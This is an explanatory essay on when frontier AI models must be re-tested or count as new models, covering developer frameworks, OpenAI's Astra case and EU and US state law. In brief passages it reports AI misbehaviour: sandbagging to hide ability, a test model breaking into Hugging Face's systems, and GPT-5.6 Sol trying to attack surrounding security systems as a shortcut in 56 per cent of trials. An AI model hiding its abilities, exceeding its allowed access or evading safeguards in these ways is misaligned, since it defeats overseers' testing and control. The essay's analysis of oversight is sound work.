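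Anyone can check whether a calendar rule has been followed, since a report either appears within six months or doesn't. But the rule doesn't account for how fast models are improving. Anthropic's example of progress doubling in speed is effective compute growing 81-fold in a year when it used to grow ninefold. Effective compute would then grow ninefold in six months instead of threefold. That is well past the fourfold increase that used to require a new test, but a six-month rule would not bring the next test forward.

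## Re-evaluation triggered by a judged gain in capability

Most frontier developers now decide whether to reassess a model by judging how much more capable it has become, though some once used fixed multiples of compute. A developer reassesses a model if it believes the model may have reached a capability threshold, or if the model seems much more capable than those it has already assessed. As with the older triggers, this can happen even if the model's stated purpose stays the same.

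### Which changes call for a new assessment

Besides regular risk reports, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to publish an analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than all those it has already analysed. If the company finds that a model it uses only internally poses significantly greater risks, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. This second rule matters because a developer's own staff may work with a new model long before any customer does.

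As under its older rule, Anthropic compares a new model with the models it has already analysed, not with its latest release, so small gains across releases still add up. The comparison is harder for specialised models. A small model trained on biology might be far better than its predecessors at virology but worse at almost everything else, and it is unclear whether that makes it "more capable".

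OpenAI's rule covers more kinds of change. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, unless an existing report on safeguards already deals with the risks. OpenAI gives four examples:

- a frontier model that it plans to release outside the company;
- an agent that substantially extends what AI systems can do, even if only OpenAI's staff will use it;
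- a significant change in the conditions under which people use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, releasing its weights or adding major features, if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply;
- an incremental update, or a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one, with an unexpectedly large gain in capability.

The third example comes closest to a new use in the FDA's sense. One of OpenAI's biology tests checks whether a model can use tools, for instance to order precursor materials online. A model that could only give advice would become more dangerous if OpenAI let it place orders, even if its weights stayed the same. In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from across the company, decides whether the framework applies.

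OpenAI then compares the model with set thresholds, regardless of what the previous model could do. There are two, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with what they could do with the tools of 2021. Because that baseline is fixed, small gains across successive models are counted together.

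OpenAI may adjust its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards. It has to announce the change, judge that overall risk does not rise meaningfully, and remain more protective than the other developer.

As of December 2025, Google DeepMind's trigger for re-evaluation was likewise meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance. A model can gain a meaningful new capability even if its average scores hardly change, as when a model that could only read code becomes able to run it. Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds, one of which led to extra cybersecurity tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

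### Fine-tuned models

Under a footnote in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a fine-tuned or compressed version of a model that was below the High thresholds will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless OpenAI has reason to believe that capability has increased significantly.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the company had backed away from a commitment to test fine-tuned models without making this clear. The framework's change log supports his point about clarity. It lists twelve changes, including one as minor as a lower priority for safety drills, but doesn't mention fine-tuned models.

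The exemption itself is easier to defend. OpenAI fine-tunes models for many minor reasons, such as a change of tone, and running a full set of weapons tests each time would take testers away from riskier models. The phrase "reason to believe" is the weak point, because without a test the company has to rely on what it expects the training to do, and is likely to miss an unexpected gain. A short automated test of every fine-tuned model would take little time and would give the company reason to believe a gain had occurred if there was one.

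The footnote's exemption also covers less than it did in 2025. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company deployed its first model with High cybersecurity capability in February 2026. The exemption doesn't cover a fine-tuned version of that model, because the original had already crossed a High threshold.

### From an automated test to a decision

Every model that the framework covers first goes through automated tests, which OpenAI calls scalable evaluations. For each test, the company sets in advance a score that would suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold. If the model scores below these levels, the Safety Advisory Group can conclude that it has not reached the High or Critical threshold and recommend no further action. If any score is higher, the group may find that the model has crossed the threshold or ask for more evidence.

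The cut-off score determines how many dangerous models the cheap tests miss. In an invented example, a company makes 100 updates in a year, and five of them cross a threshold. With a high cut-off, the tests miss one of the five and flag ten harmless updates, so experts have 14 models to examine. With a lower cut-off, the tests flag all five along with 30 harmless updates, so experts have to examine 35 models, more than twice as many, to find one more dangerous model. The extra work is probably worth it when the possible harm is a biological weapon.

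OpenAI wants the tests to show what a determined attacker could get out of the model, so its testers use the strongest settings, a version that rarely refuses, and the best available scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work). If OpenAI planned to release the weights, the testers would also fine-tune the model, because an attacker could do the same.

OpenAI treats each evaluation result as a lower bound on a model's ability. Suppose a model solves 40 per cent of a set of hacking tasks and the warning level is 50 per cent. Six months later, someone publishes a better scaffold, and the same model solves 55 per cent. OpenAI watches for new techniques like this and reassesses its evaluations "as needed", but it sets no date for retesting models that customers already use. If a model deliberately did worse in a test than in real use, which researchers call sandbagging,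 OpenAI would look for a way to bring out the hidden ability or work from a cautious upper estimate.

The deeper studies include attacks on the model by human experts, laboratory experiments and assessments by outside organisations. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one study design for assessing biological weapons risk. Novices simulate the main steps, some with access to the model and some without, and researchers measure how much the model raises their success rate. This resembles the actual danger much more closely than a written test does, but it takes far longer and needs enough participants to detect a difference.

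The Safety Advisory Group then weighs all the evidence, including how far it trusts the tests. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a report on the safeguards, and the group recommends whether to go ahead. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. The leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without them. A board committee oversees the process and can review decisions, which the board may reverse.

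### Astra

In early August 2026, OpenAI's tests of an unreleased model called Astra showed large gains in coding and cybersecurity. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of results.

A model meets the Critical cybersecurity threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity level in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal. Earlier OpenAI models had reached High at most.

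OpenAI acted before confirming the suspicion. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, isolated the testing environments, and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 August, estimates that the new monitoring system used about 20 per cent as much computation as the work it monitored. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

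On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the threshold. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Some of the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. It broke out of the browser's protective sandbox to run commands on the computer, and it separately gave an ordinary user account full control.

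This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, but it doesn't exactly match the definition, which refers to flaws of every severity in *many* critical systems. The published examples concern browsers and an operating system, so somebody had to judge that success there would carry over to other targets. That inference seems sensible and cautious, since a company that required an exact match could have gone on testing for months.

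Astra had no new stated purpose. It was a general model that OpenAI had not yet put on sale, so a regulator who compared labels would have found nothing to review. But the finding changed its permitted uses. OpenAI planned to give access to Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities only to a small group of testers at first, and later to more people who defend computer systems. Ordinary users would get a version that refused far more requests.

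The release also depended on a judgement that the safeguards were good enough. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests that used jailbreaks, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI relied on other filters to catch the rest. The company also gave both models very hard hacking tasks that offered a tempting shortcut through attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried the shortcut in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. This result is encouraging but not conclusive, because a model that recognised the shortcut as a trap would also have passed.

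OpenAI later released the model as GPT-6 Astra, the first it had placed at the Critical level. The release does not seem to have closely followed OpenAI's own 2025 framework, which requires the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI could argue that it complied, since it paused the riskiest work and set out new protections before release. But smaller-scale training continued during the pause, and the "Critical standard" existed only in a series of announcements. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

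Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. On 18 November, OpenAI published a more general account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers containment, monitoring and safeguards from research to release. As of early December, it does not appear to have published a successor to the framework. The April 2025 document therefore seems to remain the formal rule, although OpenAI's practice has moved beyond it.

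### When tests can no longer rule a threshold out

Anthropic had run into a similar difficulty in February 2026 with its threshold for AI research. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to explain in a report how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic published a report for Opus 4.6 anyway, because it had already promised one for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

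When a company is unsure whether a model has crossed the capability threshold, it can sensibly do the extra work without settling the question first, if that work is much less of a burden than a wrong answer would be. This approach helps less when the required response is a large burden, such as a long pause in training.

Re-evaluation is difficult partly because models are reaching the limits of what the tests can measure. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they would take a person. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR found Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of "at least" 16 hours, near the upper limit of its task set. A hard test can rule out a danger as long as models fail it. Once they pass nearly everything, the same test can't distinguish a model slightly above the old limit from one far above it.

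Anthropic has also reworded its thresholds. In the February 2026 version, a model reached the AI research threshold if it could compress two years of the progress made between 2018 and 2024 into one year. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve or doubling the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the first, and said this did not significantly change the substance.

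The two readings can lead to different conclusions. Suppose progress depends equally on researchers' output and computing power, and grows with the square root of each. If AI doubles researchers' output while computing power stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of √2, or about 1.4. A model with that effect would cross the threshold on the productivity reading but not on the one Anthropic chose. Anthropic's reading is closer to the underlying worry that capabilities will improve too fast for anyone to oversee, but it also makes the threshold harder to cross.

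*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff who assessed Anthropic's research judged that, by October, the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast. This finding resembles the threshold but doesn't show that it was met, because well-specified tasks are only part of what AI can do and the threshold uses the pace of 2018 to 2024 as its baseline. Outsiders can't do much to check how close the two are. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster.

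In May 2026, Anthropic revised another threshold, for help with novel chemical or biological weapons, to better match the danger it had in mind. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for such weapons. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that tests of this kind would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

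A model's success rate on whole projects can jump even if the model improves smoothly. For example, a project might have five steps, all of which must succeed. If a model gets each step right 60 per cent of the time, and the steps are independent, the whole project succeeds about 8 per cent of the time (0.6⁵). At 90 per cent per step, it succeeds about 59 per cent of the time. A company that tested only whole projects would see a very low success rate and then a sudden rise. Testing the steps separately would give earlier warning, if the company had identified the right steps.

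### Comparing capability across models

A rule that refers to a "significantly more capable" model needs a way to compare models. In late 2026, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures for pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training and before reinforcement learning. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that came next. Researchers often express it as perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that always gave the correct piece a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4.

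The loss of OpenAI's models has recently begun to fall much faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the company's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity went from falling about 2 per cent a year to about 14 per cent. The second rate is based on a few months of models, so it could easily change.

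A developer can easily calculate loss for every model, and loss can still distinguish between models that have become too strong for an exam's hardest questions. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) adds that loss can help forecast how strong a model will be after the first stage of training. But loss doesn't capture the capabilities a model gains after that stage. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A company that retested only when loss had fallen would have seen no reason to retest o3.

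The alternative is to combine many test scores, as Ho and colleagues did. The research group Epoch AI publishes such an index, and Kaplan compares its trend with Anthropic's loss curve. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 per cent acceleration in the best scores to April 2024, around the time that developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's loss did not start falling faster until almost two years later. The two series cover different sets of models, but the gap suggests that a trigger based on loss would have missed much of the progress made during those two years.

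An index score has a margin of error. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of about 154, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. A new model that scored 157 might not be better, so the index can't be used to settle a dispute over a three-point gain, though it could be for a gap as large as the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3.

Developers could also manipulate a measure that had consequences. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on perplexity and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models better. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) supports the idea but shows how a company could cheat. A model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it assigns zero probability to text containing one, yet it could be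 extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick but might struggle with a subtler one, such as an unusual choice of training data, or with an honest change of method that happened to raise perplexity.

The objection is weaker against a rule about testing. A company that has to stop when it reaches a strict limit has a strong reason to cheat, but it has much less to gain if the only consequence is another round of tests. Larsen and colleagues also think that an outside body could fairly easily build a shared set of texts for measuring every company's models, which would make different developers' figures comparable.

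### Whether developers should judge their own models

Judgement has a practical advantage over any single number because the dangers differ so much. A company wants to know whether a novice could build a weapon or whether a model could break into a power station, and it can't learn either from loss or compute. OpenAI gave another reason in its 2025 framework: advances in reasoning let it improve models with less training than before, so it was releasing them more often and needed tests that could keep up. Experts can also respond to evidence that no rule covers, as OpenAI did when it slowed work on Astra after a few days of results.

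A company can also misjudge what its models can do. During a test in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), Pachocki says OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated the model's capabilities. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. This class of models is easier to define in advance. Someone still has to decide whether a new model is as capable as Sol, but fewer decisions depend on a guess about a particular danger.

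The more basic objection is that the developer both sets the threshold and decides whether its model has crossed it. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI had removed persuasion from its framework that year. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm (death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) and that usage policies were a better way to deal with it. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi found this unconvincing. Whoever is right, a model could now become much better at manipulating people without coming closer to any of OpenAI's thresholds.

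Even where a policy sets a threshold, its wording leaves the company room for judgment. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework isn't much of a commitment, because OpenAI does not state how sure it must be that its safeguards work. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi wrote that the fundamental design principle of Anthropic's 2026 policy is flexibility. A flexible policy can improve as the science does, but an outsider will rarely be able to show that the company has broken it.

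It can also be hard to find out who does the judging. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes this (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Outside review would answer part of the objection. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that when Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it promised an independent review only if the company had significantly redacted its report and the model was "highly capable", which is a very high bar. In April, Anthropic let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, authorise reviews and approve reviewers. That takes one decision away from the managers whose work is under review.

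Both companies have since turned to assessors who work inside the firm. In November 2026, OpenAI announced a pilot in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, in which METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Anthropic plans to give several outside organisations access comparable to its own risk assessors', according to *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Assessors with that access could dispute a finding that a model is not "significantly more capable" while there is still time to test the model. METR's experience with redactions suggests that assessors will also need the right to publish enough evidence for others to follow the argument.

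## When a modified model counts as a new model in law

Frontier safety frameworks began as voluntary policies, but developers of the most capable models now have legal duties as well. The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and California's law on frontier models followed in January 2026. When someone changes a model that is already on the market, the EU decides whether it counts as a new model mainly by how much computation the change used, while California, New York and Illinois leave much of that decision to the developer.

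### The one-third rule

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk is the EU AI Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most advanced models. Because such changes are hard to measure, the Commission's indicative test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original.

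For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the limit is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The Commission gives a formula that shows how much training this means for many large language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

A model with 200 billion parameters reaches 10²⁵ operations after training on about 8.3 trillion tokens, or short pieces of text. A company would have to train it on about 2.8 trillion more tokens to become a provider. That would take 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips about 78 days if they run at half their peak speed, as the Commission assumes. Fine-tuning the whole model on a billion tokens of the company's own documents would use 1.2 × 10²¹ operations, about one part in 8,300 of the original training.

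The European Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach the limit and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. Its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

It chose a relative limit because training a larger model on the same data takes more computation. With a fixed limit, two companies could modify their models by training them on the same documents, and only the one with the larger model would become a provider.

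Developers often keep their training compute secret. If a modifier can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of a legal threshold. That threshold is 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and 10²³ for any other general-purpose model. The table assumes that only models above 10²⁵ operations have systemic risk.

| Original training compute | Limit if the modifier knows it | Limit if it doesn't |
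|---|---|---|
| 9 × 10²⁴ | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²² |
| 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

The two fallback figures differ by a factor of 100, although the first two models in the table are nearly the same size. A modifier of the smaller one has a strong reason to find or estimate the true figure. Estimates only have to be accurate to within 30 per cent, so a company that estimates that its modification used 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations might have used 3.9 × 10²⁴, which is over the limit for a model trained with 10²⁵.

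A company that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and assess and reduce that risk. The Commission reasons that the original developer could not have foreseen what such extensive retraining would do.

### What the one-third rule misses

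Compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is. With far less than a third of the original compute, a company could fine-tune an openly available model to answer pathogen questions that the original refused. Under the Commission's wording, that might still be a significant change in systemic risk, because the one-third figure is only indicative. But the FAQ presents the figure almost as a fixed rule, and most companies will probably treat it as one.

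Successive modifications are another difficulty. Suppose one company adds 30 per cent to a model's training compute, and a second company then adds 30 per cent to the new total. The resulting model has 69 per cent more training compute than the original. If each company compares its work only with the version it started from, neither becomes a provider. The Commission doesn't explain whether the second company should use the original model as its baseline.

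The Commission's method of counting computation leaves a further gap. For a model with systemic risk, a company must include the computation used to generate private training data, even for examples it later discarded, but it doesn't have to include the computation used to train a larger "teacher" model whose behaviour it copies into a smaller one. A modifier could therefore benefit from a model that took a great deal of computation to train while counting little of it.

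### The original developer's own updates

A developer that retrains its own model doesn't become the provider of a new one, however much computation it uses. The European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run that builds its general abilities, and to include everything the developer does to the model afterwards, before or after release.

A customer that adds 40 per cent to a model's training compute would thus become the provider of a modified model, while the original developer could do the same work without its model counting as new. This difference is partly justified because the original developer already has a provider's duties. It must keep the technical documentation up to date and, if the model has systemic risk, continue assessing that risk for as long as the model exists.

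Later training also counts towards the threshold for systemic risk, which is 10²⁵ operations. If a developer uses 8 × 10²⁴ operations for pre-training and another 3 × 10²⁴ for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will.

This broad idea of a model's life gives some developers more time to comply. Those that put a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027, and the Commission applies that later date throughout the model's life. A developer could therefore greatly improve an old model during those two years and keep the later deadline, while a competitor that started a new pre-training run would have to comply at once.

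### Measuring behaviour instead

The Commission's Joint Research Centre published an alternative by outside experts, *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025). They point out that the Act's test of substantial modification doesn't carry over to general-purpose models, because these have no intended purpose. They suggest asking how much a modified model's behaviour differs from the original's. A regulator could measure this directly by testing both models, or estimate it from facts about the modification, such as its cost.

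**Comparing abilities.** For direct measurement, the researchers prefer to score each model's ability in four broad cognitive domains and add up the differences:

d = Σ |Cₒ,ᵢ − Cₐ,ᵢ|

Here Cₒ,ᵢ is the original model's score in domain *i*, and Cₐ,ᵢ is the altered model's. In an invented example, the original scores 3 in every domain. An update that raises every score by 0.5 gives a distance of 2, and so does an update that raises only one score, by 2, although a safety tester would probably worry much more about the second. A measure based on the largest single difference would give 0.5 for the first update and 2 for the second.

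Pacchiardi and colleagues chose the sum because it adds up over a series of updates. If two updates each move the model 1.2 points in the same direction, the model ends up 2.4 points from the original. A regulator with a limit of 2 points would see that the two updates together exceed it, as long as the regulator compared the latest version with the original rather than with the previous version.

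Like other overall scores, these can miss a narrow but dangerous gain. They also miss changes in how a model tends to behave. The GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter its users might have left all four scores almost unchanged. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's tendencies, and so its risks, can change while its abilities stay the same. They suggest adding a profile of tendencies in later work.

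**Comparing answers.** Their other direct method gives both models the same multiple-choice questions and measures how often they agree, beyond what chance would produce. The measure, called CAPA, is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

For each question, the tester multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option and adds the results. The average over all questions is the observed agreement. The expected agreement is what two unrelated models with the same accuracy would reach. If *p* and *q* are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option, and every question has *n* options, it is

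expected agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) ÷ (n − 1)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated ones would. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly, and each is certain of every answer. The expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 ÷ 3, or about 0.65. If they choose the same option on 90 questions, κ is about 0.71. If they match on only 65, κ is about zero, even though their accuracy is unchanged.

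CAPA could therefore flag a model that is no more capable than the original but makes different mistakes. It could also miss an important gain, because overall agreement stays high when a modified model improves only on a few of the hardest questions and answers the rest as before. The result depends heavily on the choice of questions, so a regulator worried about biological weapons would have to include enough biology questions.

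There is some evidence that CAPA reflects real differences between models. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite experiments by Goel and colleagues, who devised the measure. The more similar two models were by CAPA, the more biased one was in the other's favour when grading its answers, and the less one gained from training on the other's labels. Those experiments compared pairs of models and did not look for the point at which a modified model becomes a new one. CAPA also works best when testers can see the probabilities behind each answer. A simpler version does not need them, but it predicted such effects less well.

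Testing every modified model would be expensive, so the researchers also consider proxies for how much a model has changed, such as the cost of the modification, the computation it used, and the amount and variety of its data. The one-third rule is one such proxy. These proxies can be inaccurate because training methods differ in efficiency. Some methods update only a small set of added parameters and can change a model's behaviour with much less computation than full retraining.

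Removing a skill from a model is also much easier than adding one. Quantisation, which stores a model's parameters less precisely to save memory, can make a model worse with almost no training, so it would never trigger a rule based on computation.

Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore want regulators to check a proxy before relying on it. A laboratory would modify several models by the same method at different strengths, measure how far their abilities changed, and see whether the proxy had predicted the changes. For example, it could store GPT-2 and two other language models at 8, 6 and 4 bits per parameter. The researchers did not run this experiment. They also do not suggest how large a change should make a model new, which they consider a policy choice.

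These methods would suit a dispute over an important model better than everyday use. A company that fine-tunes a model can calculate in minutes how much computation it used, but to measure a change in behaviour it would need agreed tests and access to the original model. A regulator could keep the one-third rule as a first filter and order direct tests when a modification below the threshold looked dangerous.

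### When a developer must update its report

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice gives developers of models with systemic risk one way to meet their duties. Its rules on updates, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, don't require anyone to decide whether a model is new. Before release, the developer writes a report for the Commission's AI Office that explains why the model's risks are acceptable. It must update that report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the explanation. The Code's examples include:

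- a material change in what the model can do, how it tends to behave or what it can access, for instance through further training, new tools or more computation at answer time;
- a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems;
- a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one;
- new evidence that the earlier tests were materially inaccurate.

The example about use is the closest thing in these rules to a review of a new purpose. Suppose a developer learns that power companies have begun to let its chat model control equipment. Even if the developer has changed nothing, it would have to reassess the model if its explanation of the risks assumed that a person would read every answer. The one-third rule would not apply, because nobody had done any further training.

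A developer that deliberately changes a model must finish the full assessment and the updated report before it releases the change. In other cases, it has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish them. The developer must normally send the update to the AI Office within five business days of completing it.

Developers must also update the report on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed, if they will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. Between full assessments, they run lighter tests at points they choose, which can be based on time, training compute or new kinds of access.

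### The lighter path for similarly safe models

To use the "similarly safe or safer" exemption, a developer compares its model with a reference model, one risk at a time. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code's publication, or have gone through the full assessment with a report to the AI Office. The developer must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to think that model's risks are unacceptable.

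The new model must then meet three conditions. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause the harm in question. Its scores on simple tests of general and dangerous abilities must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer must also know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. The Code allows minor gains in ability if they don't materially increase the risk.

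A model that qualifies doesn't need tests by independent outside evaluators. It is also exempt from the six-monthly updates if it qualifies for every risk the developer has identified. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers don't have to publish summaries of their reports on such models either.

This seems a sensible way to save effort. If outside experts have already tested a model, they would probably learn little from testing a smaller, cheaper version of it. In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, a speaker said the clause is broad and helps keep the Code focused on the frontier.

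If each new model could serve as the reference for the next, minor gains could add up, as small losses can in medical software. The Code seems to limit this by requiring a newer reference model to have completed the full assessment, but it doesn't specify whether a shortened assessment is enough.

The safeguard is weaker for models released before the Code, because they can serve as references without that assessment. If a developer later finds that a reference model was less safe than it had thought, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete the work it skipped, and people could be using the new model throughout that time.

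### "Substantially modified" in three American states

California's SB 53 requires a new report when a developer releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The developer must publish the report no later than the release and state the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. A system card that contains all this information meets the reporting requirement.

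SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it determines when its models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". Smaller frontier developers also need a new report for a substantially modified model, but they don't have to publish a framework, so neither the law nor a document of their own defines the term for them.

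The law also doesn't specify how much detail these reports must give about intended uses, so they can be as vague about purpose as many model cards are.

Unlike the EU, California doesn't set a separate test for companies that modify other people's models. A company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computation to pass the threshold. A start-up that fine-tunes an openly available frontier model for a week would probably have no duties under SB 53, even if it removed the model's safeguards.

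New York and Illinois copied much of this approach. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois law, SB 315, followed in July. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an emerging common approach among states. Neither the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) nor the version of SB 315 in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines "substantially modified".

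| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Defines "substantially modified" | No | No | No |
| Who sets the test | Large developers, in their frameworks | Large developers, "in detail" | Large developers, in their frameworks |
| New report must state intended uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
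| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |

New York's law could become more precise than California's, because developers must describe their approach "in detail" and a new state office can make rules. The office might use that power to explain the phrase, but the law doesn't require it to.

Illinois adds the strongest check by requiring an independent auditor to report each year on whether a large developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements on frameworks and transparency reports. The auditor could review a year of updates to see whether the developer had applied its own test honestly, but can do little if the test is vague. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

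The Illinois timetable may also leave a gap. In the version of the bill that passed its first chamber, large developers don't have to publish a framework until January 2028, but the duty to report on substantially modified models has no such delay. For a year, developers would have to report without having to explain what triggers a report. The largest developers, however, will already have written frameworks for California.

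There is a reasonable case for letting developers define the phrase. A developer knows its own models best, and lawmakers would struggle to write a definition that covered fine-tuning, new tools and methods not yet invented. But a developer can choose a test that few of its updates will meet. A law could leave the details to developers and still set a minimum, for example by counting any update as substantial if it crosses one of the developer's own capability thresholds.

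### Capable models below the thresholds

All three state laws apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, December 2026), the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released that year used fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. If the laws count operations as Kaplan does, those models are not frontier models under them, and SB 53 requires no transparency report on them or on modified versions, unless later training takes the total past 10²⁶. Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, but another developer could legally train a similar model without publishing one.

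According to the same article, public estimates of these models' training compute have typically been too high, so an outsider relying on them could easily conclude that SB 53 covers a model when it does not.

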